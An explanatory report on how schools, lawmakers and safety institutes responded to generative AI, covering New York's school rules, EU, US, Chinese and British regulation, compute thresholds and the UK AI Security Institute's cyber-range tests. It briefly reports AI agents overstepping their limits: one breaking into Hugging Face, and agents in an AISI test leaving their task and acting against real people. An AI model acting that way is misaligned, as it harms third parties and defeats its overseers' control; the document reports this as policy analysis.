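New York City reversed its block on ChatGPT in May 2023. Banks, then the city's schools chancellor, explained the change in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear and risk" had led the schools to overlook how the technology could help teachers and students, and that students would need to understand it in their working lives. He promised a toolkit for teachers and a collection of examples from the city's schools. The block and its reversal both came within six months of ChatGPT's release, so New York was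 quick to notice AI and make rules about it, but nobody had much evidence for either decision.

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of all students in the system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High-school students will take two 45-minute lessons on AI, and up to 50,000 of them may join supervised pilots of five tools, some for as little as 15 minutes a week. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* says they may not use it for grading or for decisions about students. This is clearer than any guidance most of the teachers Gallup surveyed had received.

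The second restriction is better designed than the first. It distinguishes between ages, makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities, and sets April 2027 as the date for a panel of teachers, parents and others to recommend what should follow. But Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that the city announced the policy eight days before term. It was disabling AI features in 38 programs already in its schools but hadn't said which. Officials also admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI the schools were using, so it will be difficult to say in April what the moratorium changed.

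The city's review of software has a similar gap. It checks privacy and security, according to Samuels, but not yet whether a tool helps students learn. The moratorium also can't stop a 13-year-old from opening a chatbot at home, where much of the trouble with essays began. In effect, the city is buying time, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, to do work it could have started in 2023.

### Universities and the failure of detection

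University students adopted AI faster than schoolteachers did. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found that the share of undergraduates using generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% in its 2024 survey to 88% in its 2025 survey. In the later survey, 80% thought their university's AI policy was clear, but only 36% said the university had helped them develop AI skills. So British universities explained their rules better than American schools did, but it isn't clear that they taught AI skills any better.

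Universities that still rely on take-home essays need a way to know who wrote them, and many hoped that software could tell. In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector that, in the company's own tests, correctly flagged 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If a lecturer ran 100 essays through it and a chatbot had written 20 of them, it would flag about five of those 20 and about seven of the 80 written by students, so most of the flags would be wrong. OpenAI withdrew the detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

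In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven other detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61% of the essays as AI-written. Later products may well be more accurate, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest work would still flag 500 essays a year at a university that checks 50,000 honest ones. Half of the school students in RAND's 2025 data worried about being falsely accused, according to eSchool News.

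Schools and universities can change their assessments so that they don't need to detect AI use. The University of Sydney, for example, separates supervised assessments, in which it can control the use of AI, from open ones, in which students may use it. This rule needn't change with each new model, but it requires more rooms and staff time. Supervised exams are also a poor test of whether students can produce long, independent work, which universities especially want them to learn to do.

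### National programmes in South Korea, Estonia and China

Countries with more centralised school systems can avoid having different rules in each district. South Korea introduced digital textbooks with built-in AI in March 2025, starting with a few subjects and year groups. In August, after complaints from teachers and parents, its parliament reclassified them from official textbooks to optional materials. The reversal took five months, about as long as New York's reversal in the opposite direction in 2023.

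Estonia began its AI Leap programme in September 2025, with plans to give about 20,000 upper-secondary students access to AI tools and to train their teachers. In 2025 China's education ministry told schools that primary pupils shouldn't use open-ended text generators on their own, and New York later set limits by age too. The city of Beijing required its schools to teach at least eight hours of AI lessons a year, more than five times what New York's high-school students will get from their two compulsory modules.

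Estonia's plan looks the most like adaptation because it pairs access with training. But all three programmes are best documented at the stage of setting rules. A central government can evidently adopt a national policy as quickly as an American district drafts one. South Korea's experience suggests that teachers and parents may then undo the policy if nobody has persuaded them to support it.

### Did any of it help pupils learn?

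In March 2026, Stanford researchers reviewed the causal evidence in their repository of studies on AI in education. They found 20 strong causal studies, out of more than 1,100 papers according to K-12 Dive, or 818 according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who updated the review in November. On either count, roughly one paper in 50 provided strong evidence of how AI had affected students or teachers.

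The March review covered papers up to September 2025, and none of its strong studies of AI tools for students took place in an American school. So for almost three years after ChatGPT's release, American districts were writing policies with almost no strong evidence from American schools. The November update adds 32 studies, for a total of 52, and five of the 52 tested tools on students in American schools. The team draws mainly on preprints and uses a language model for the first round of screening, so it may have missed some good studies, but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

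A newer study comes close to measuring the harm that schools feared. Rismanchian and colleagues used data from an online maths platform that sets both text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, and graph problems, which take more effort to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. They also did worse on text problems, relative to graph problems, in supervised tests, where cheating would have been harder.

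The natural explanation is that students had let a chatbot do the practice and so hadn't learned the material. The comparison is useful because anything that made students worse at maths in general, such as the after-effects of the pandemic, should have affected both kinds of problem. A decline in reading could still explain some of the difference in test results, but it wouldn't easily explain why students began to spend less time on text problems.

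How students use AI seems to matter, although the evidence is mixed. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay on it, with or without AI. The group with AI knew more about the subject both immediately afterwards and a week later. But students who had mainly used AI to draft the essay lost their writing advantage when they wrote unaided. This second result is exploratory because the students chose how to use the AI, and those who had it write for them may have differed in other ways.

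Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more promising for explaining new material than for producing work, but that neither use reliably improves learning. Results can depend on how the tool is designed. When Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a maths platform for American middle schools, pupils improved on the material they had practised only if the software made them answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Even then, the researchers found no significant overall improvement on a later test.

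This is relevant to New York's moratorium. According to a press-conference transcript from the NYC Mayor's Office (2026), the mayor said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle-school pupils, apart from research sponsored by the companies that stand to profit. That was somewhat too sweeping, given the result for middle schools, but the evidence is limited enough to justify caution with younger children. There is equally little evidence on whether keeping AI out of their classrooms helps them.

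Giving teachers AI tools also carries risks. In a trial in Türkiye, secondary teachers received a general AI assistant and used it mostly to generate teaching materials, which they accepted with few changes. Their students became less motivated, although nobody had told them about the AI. Test scores didn't change significantly overall, but they fell among students whose teachers had been less effective before the trial. Other trials went better. At one American university, teaching assistants who got AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback in the same time, and its quality was higher. Their students made better revisions but did no better on a later test.

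This research tests tools and ways of using them. Its main limitation for judging whether schools have adapted is that a district can't use it to tell whether its policy, training day or ban reduced the harm. Because districts now have such different rules, researchers could find out by giving the same unaided tests to similar pupils under each kind of policy and following them for a few years.

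## Did lawmakers keep pace?

Lawmakers wrote rules for chatbots faster than most American schools trained teachers to use chatbots, but some of the most important rules took years to become enforceable. China had binding rules on generative AI less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. In the European Union, parliamentary committees agreed on duties for the models behind chatbots less than six months after the release, but the European Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking the final rules until August 2026. The United States Congress had passed no law on frontier models by the start of December 2026.

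### Adoption and enforcement

A law can be in force for a year before a particular duty starts, and regulators may have to wait another year before they can penalise a breach. News reports often treat a law's adoption as the moment when companies must obey it, so the table separates these dates for the main laws and orders. Numbers in brackets are months since ChatGPT's release, and "enforceable" means an authority could act against a company that broke the rule.

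| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 (4) | July 2023 (7) | August 2023 (8½) | August 2023 (8½) |
| US: executive order on AI | – | October 2023 (11) | October 2023 (11) | January 2024 (14); revoked January 2025 (26) |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | May 2023 (5) | May 2024 (18) | August 2024 (20); duties apply from August 2025 (32) | August 2026 (44) |
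| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | April 2021 (19 before) | May 2024 (18) | August 2024 (20) | December 2027 (60) or August 2028 (68) |
| Colorado: AI Act | April 2024 (16) | May 2024 (18) | Never; replaced May 2026 (41) | Never |
| California: SB 53 | January 2025 (25) | September 2025 (34) | January 2026 (37) | January 2026 (37) |
| New York: RAISE Act | March 2025 (27) | December 2025 (37) | January 2027 (49) | January 2027 (49) |

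These measures went from proposal to adoption in about a year or less, except for the EU's high-risk rules, which took three years. The wait between adoption and enforcement varies much more. It was about one month in China, three in California and 26 for the EU's general-purpose rules, and it will be at least 42 for the high-risk rules. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because Chinese regulators can issue measures without a parliament's consent and SB 53 requires much less of companies than the AI Act does.

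### How the EU added rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a language model. The draft classified AI mainly by use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk and would have had to meet strict requirements. A chatbot doesn't fit this scheme well, because the same model can both screen applicants and write poems.

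The member states' governments had started to discuss general-purpose systems before ChatGPT existed. They adopted a common position six days after its release, according to a timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including business registration requirement*. The position covered such systems but left the Commission to work out the detailed requirements later. On 11 May 2023, two committees of the European Parliament went further and agreed on direct obligations for providers of foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

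The new duties nearly became voluntary. France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead, Agence Europe reported, but Parliament's approach mostly prevailed in the December 2023 deal. Under the final rules, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over the AI.

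The EU settled the substance of its rules about a year after ChatGPT's release, which is quick for a law covering 27 countries. The Commission could not fine companies for breaches until 32 months after that deal, or 44 months after the release. In between, lawyers finalised the text, Parliament and the governments voted, companies got a year to prepare for their duties, and the Commission then had to wait another year before it could enforce them. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index when negotiators reached the deal, and Claude Fable 5 led it by the time the Commission could issue fines.

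Some of this waiting had a purpose. The Act is worded generally, so companies needed a code of practice to show them what a decent risk assessment looks like, and experts only finished the code in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign at all. These signatures suggest that the law had started to affect companies before the Commission could fine them, though they don't show how well the companies follow the code.

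### What the EU has enforced

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents and access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

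The Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered model security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the Office's informal talks on compliance.

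That second number suggests that a rule without penalties had limited effect on companies other than the large, closely watched developers. The duty to publish a summary had applied for a year and the AI Office had been offering help, yet dozens of companies had done neither of the things the office wanted. Some may have had a legal excuse, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

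*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Neither these questions nor the August requests had led to a fine or a corrective order by late November. In an open letter to EU leaders, several research groups and two members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to go on to use its other powers, up to taking a model off the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

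Four months is too short to call this weak enforcement. Competition and privacy cases often take years, and a regulator that fined a company before questioning it would probably lose in court.

Regulators have sometimes acted faster under older laws. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. OpenAI restored it about a month later with clearer privacy information and an age check. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company contested in court. In January 2026 the Commission used the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, to investigate X over sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Counting only new AI laws therefore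 makes governments look slower than they were, at least for harms that existing laws covered.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The high-risk rules are the oldest part of the AI Act and will be the last to apply. They cover AI in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit, education and biometric identification, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The first group originally had until August 2026 to comply and the second until August 2027, but an amending law of July 2026, known as the Omnibus, moved these deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

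The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons. Companies were supposed to have technical standards that turned the law's general requirements into specific tests and procedures, but the standards were late. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules. According to the preamble, compliance without these standards and authorities would have cost much more than expected. Euronews (2025) reported that the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause on similar grounds in July 2025.

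Consumer and civil-rights groups had three main objections. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), more than 40 organisations argued that the industry now complaining about late standards was mainly responsible for delaying them. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added that people would be exposed for longer, without the safeguards the Act had promised, to systems that might, for example, refuse them credit. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, a similar coalition complained that the Commission had produced no impact assessment for its proposal.

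The charge against industry is plausible, since companies supply many of the people who write technical standards, but it comes from campaigners and doesn't explain the whole delay. Some governments still hadn't appointed a supervisor two years after the Act came into force, and industry can't be blamed for that. The objection about exposure is harder to answer, because the AI systems were already in use. The postponement gave companies more time to adapt by reducing protection for the people they assess.

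BEUC got part of what it wanted. The Commission had proposed that the rules apply only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, or on the two new dates at the latest. BEUC argued that any extension should at least be unconditional, and the final law has fixed dates.

Practice will change even later than those dates suggest. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruiter could therefore buy a screening tool in 2029 that doesn't meet those requirements. This exemption may matter less for AI products than it would for lifts or boilers, because AI products change often, but it gives companies a reason to leave old designs alone.

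The Omnibus also weakened a rule that already applied. The Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the burden on small firms. The rule is a small part of the law, but it was one of the few parts that required organisations to prepare their own staff.

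### The United States: states pass laws and Congress argues about them

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first substantial American response. It used a Cold War law on industrial production to require developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Presidents can issue executive orders and revoke their predecessors' orders quickly because neither requires a vote in Congress.

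States have since done most of the legislating. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Only a few of these concern frontier models.

California came close to passing such a law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

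Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which is mostly about transparency. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own plan, but the company largely decides what goes in it.

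SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, but two other California bills from 2025 addressed that gap. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers with a certificate some protection if they were sued. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct. A practical difficulty with audits, as both bills illustrate, is that someone first has to decide who is qualified to do them.

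New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office to oversee them. Illinois has a frontier measure, SB 315. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists it with the California and New York laws as a target of the federal bill described below.

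Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024, on discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, then postponed its start to 30 June 2026. Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026) reports that Musk's company xAI then sued to stop the law and that the federal Justice Department joined the case. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on giving people notice. The original never took effect, so a count of AI laws passed in 2024 would overstate Colorado's progress.

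Congress has spent much of its effort debating whether federal law should override, or "pre-empt", these state laws. Technology companies argue that they can't reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules. CCIA estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, though most of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption it assumes would follow. Opponents reply that pre-emption without a strong federal law would leave nobody in charge.

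The main attempts so far are:

- **July 2025:** the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **Late 2025:** supporters failed to attach a ban to the annual defence bill.
- **December 2025:** President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.
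- **June 2026:** Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would stop states regulating how companies develop AI models for three years.
- **July 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act.

The June draft would have given the federal government more power over AI developers than any state has under its existing frontier-model law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have had to give licensed auditors access to their records and systems every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. These requirements would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, which is sensible for a law about a fast-changing technology.

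In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. The federal government therefore has about as few rules for frontier developers as it had when ChatGPT came out, apart from a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. The delay also makes a national law harder to pass. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that the longer Congress waits, the more state laws it will have to reconcile.

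### China moved first and Britain waited

China's regulators adopted rules on AI-generated images, audio and text five days before ChatGPT's release. They published draft rules on generative AI services in April 2023 and issued the final version in July. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their models' output was true, but the final version requires effective measures to improve accuracy, which companies can take. It also exempts models that the public can't use.

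Companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer influential chatbots to the public. Baidu, the search company, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024, regulators had registered 302 generative AI services. Further rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

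China kept pace partly by making its companies wait for the regulator's approval before they could reach the public, whereas American developers released their products and left lawmakers to catch up. Requiring approval gives a government time to act, but it isn't clear that the Chinese government used that time mainly to make people safer. The rules also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a company can pass much of the assessment by censoring political answers.

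Britain has so far passed no law aimed at developers of the most powerful AI models. In a March 2023 paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles to AI within their own fields, with no new law. In July 2024, a new government said it would seek to legislate for these developers, but its AI update of September 2026 lists no such bill. Britain has a well-regarded safety institute, but it relies on companies agreeing to have their models tested.

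### Thresholds based on training compute

Several laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to define which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Biden's order, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

A common approximation for language models is:

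training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). That training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both.

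The measure was attractive because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because models with more training compute had generally been more capable. But it counts only the computing used to make the model. Producing an answer takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so our 70-billion-parameter model uses about 7 × 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses about 100 times as many. If it makes 100 such attempts and picks the best, it uses about 10,000 times as many. The answers may be much better, but the model's training compute is still 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

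OpenAI's first reasoning models, which caused the largest jump in Epoch AI's index, worked this way. When they came out in September 2024, the AI Act had been in force for six weeks, and its duties for general-purpose models would not apply for almost another 11 months. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. The assumption behind the thresholds had therefore weakened considerably before any regulator could enforce a law based on it.

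(Reasoning models do need extra training, which counts towards the total. The problem is that a fairly small amount of it lets the model make good use of a great deal of computing later.)

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips and methods improve, more companies can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, including some whose models are well behind the best. A regulator may then spend time on models that no longer pose an unusual risk.

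The thresholds are still a reasonable way to decide which companies should answer a regulator's questions. The companies with the most capable models also have the most computing power, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are very likely to be covered however they divide it between training and use. California adds a revenue test of $500 million for its stricter duties, which also covers the largest companies. In Europe, the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new law. But thresholds are a poor test of which models are dangerous, and are most likely to miss small models trained on the outputs of a larger one, especially if anyone can download them.

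### Was it prudent to wait?

Those who favour waiting can point to several laws that needed revision before they applied. Colorado rewrote its act, the EU postponed its high-risk rules, and reasoning models weakened the case for compute thresholds within weeks after the AI Act entered into force. A legislature that had written detailed technical requirements in 2023 would probably have got many of them wrong. Companies also spend money complying with bad rules and may then resist better ones.

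But this argument is weak for rules that don't depend on how models work, such as a duty to report serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and a regulator's power to demand truthful answers. Governments could have adopted these in 2023 without predicting reasoning models, and the incident reports would have helped them write the more technical rules later.

The consequences of not having them became clear in July 2026, when an AI agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Soares notes that the Commission's powers to investigate began only days after the case became public. In the United States, SB 53's reporting duty had applied for about six months, but no federal law required OpenAI to tell the federal government.

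Waiting is also more defensible when a government uses the time to learn. The EU did this to some extent with its code of practice. Britain did it by testing models, but didn't turn what it learned into law. It is harder to say the same of Congress. It had four years to learn what worked from state laws and company disclosures, but spent about a year and a half of that time mainly on whether states should be allowed to keep regulating AI.

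## Did safety institutes make governments better able to respond?

Within five months of ChatGPT's release, Britain began to set up a team to test leading AI models. Its tests now give officials independent evidence about some models before the public can use them. That evidence has led to software fixes and official advice, and may have helped bring in some money. Examples of it changing a model's release or a law are much harder to find.

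### What a safety institute does

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. To test a model, it needs access, which the developer usually provides before release. The developer may also switch off the safeguards so that testers can see abilities they would otherwise block. The institute then sets the model tasks, compares the results with those of earlier models, and reports to the developer and to ministers. Others decide how to act on the findings. For example, the developer decides whether to release the model, and a hospital's IT department decides whether to update its computers.

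*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and AISI published its results on 1 December. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the Prime Minister saw the findings before he said on 30 November that it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. AISI had its results before the release, but most organisations that might need to defend themselves heard about them two weeks after the release.

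### How the institutes developed

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech.

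AISI is part of the government's science department. In 2025 its website listed funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government AI body in the world. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on voluntary arrangements, such as the partnership with Microsoft that it announced in May 2026, which covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

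The Biden administration announced an American institute in November 2023 and put it inside the government's standards agency, with up to $10 million in its first year. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to focus on national-security risks and on assessing foreign models. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) mentioned working with a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be the same body under another name. The American institute survived the change of president, unlike Biden's executive order on AI.

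In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of safety institutes, whose members have since run joint tests. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries now have bodies like AISI, and several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Sharing software makes testing cheaper, but each institute still needs a developer to give it a model to test.

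### Did Britain notice AI's hacking ability sooner?

AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, at first by questioning chatbots and later with short technical challenges. It now also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. Its 2026 results on three of these ranges were:

| Published | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
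| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

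The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Across all its attempts, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network was small and weakly defended, nobody was watching for intruders, and the model started with access to the network. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

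AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, much as METR measures time horizons. In November 2025 it estimated that this length, at an 80% success rate, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. Task length nearly triples in a year at the first rate and grows almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

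The exact rate is uncertain, for similar reasons to METR's. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks, and Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time. But the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single earlier model is left out, so the acceleration doesn't depend on one unusual result.

Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder. AISI spent five months building it with a security company, gave it stronger defences and left no deliberate way in. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Test builders evidently face the same problem as lawmakers, since the models can improve a great deal before the work is finished.

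The result doesn't mean these models can break into any company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team responded to the attacks, and AISI had disabled one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

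AISI's tests gave Britain little early notice of what Mythos Preview could do, since they mainly confirmed what Anthropic had already announced. This was still valuable, because a company's description of its own product is weak evidence and AISI gives rival companies' models the same test. The tests were more timely for GPT-6.2 Astra, where AISI had strong results several days before the release.

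AISI did worse with GPT-6 Astra. It tested that model before release as well, but didn't publish the Zero Energy result until almost 13 weeks after the first customers got access. One reason may be an accident that AISI reported in August, when AI agents in one of its own cyber tests went outside their assigned task and acted against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra during that pause.

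AISI also found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This measurement may be more useful to defenders than any single test, and it is close to a direct measurement of Toner's adaptation buffer. It suggests that in cybersecurity the buffer lasts around half a year and is getting shorter.

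### What happened after the findings

The clearest results are repairs to the AI systems themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on someone's behalf, and said it had fixed them within one business day. Developers have good reason to act on such findings, because the flaws take little work to fix and could embarrass them.

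Cases in which a test result stopped or delayed a release are harder to find. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra four days after AISI finished testing it. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI released it with safeguards against dangerous requests and extra checks on users who want wider access. The company may have strengthened these measures because of what AISI found, but outsiders can't tell.

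In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, nearly twice its earlier annual funding, though the money may cover several years. The same package included £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The announcement came two days after organisations around the world shut down websites because AI had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. AISI's findings probably helped the case for more money, but the shutdowns and the summer's accidents at AI companies explain the timing at least as well.

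The findings have not led to a British law on frontier models. AISI wants to help developers agree on good practice, which could later become formal standards, and says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on them.

The NCSC issued defensive advice soon after the Zero Energy results, but that advice had been available for years. The NCSC told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours and practise their response to an attack. It also said that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that none of the advice was new. AISI had also recommended regular updates and strict access controls when it published the Mythos result in April.

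That the basic advice still holds is good news, since an organisation that followed it in April didn't waste its money. But the NCSC would have had less need to repeat it so urgently if most organisations had already acted. The week before, an AI-assisted attack had disabled many of the online services of Britain's benefits department, according to TRT Haber. (Software companies did begin a large effort to patch their products around the time of the Mythos test, but that was because Anthropic gave them early access to the model.)

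### Does voluntary access make the institutes too dependent?

An institute that can't require companies to hand over their models can lose access when it most needs it. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that Anthropic hadn't given AISI Claude Mythos 5.1 and had said that only a set of American organisations could use it.

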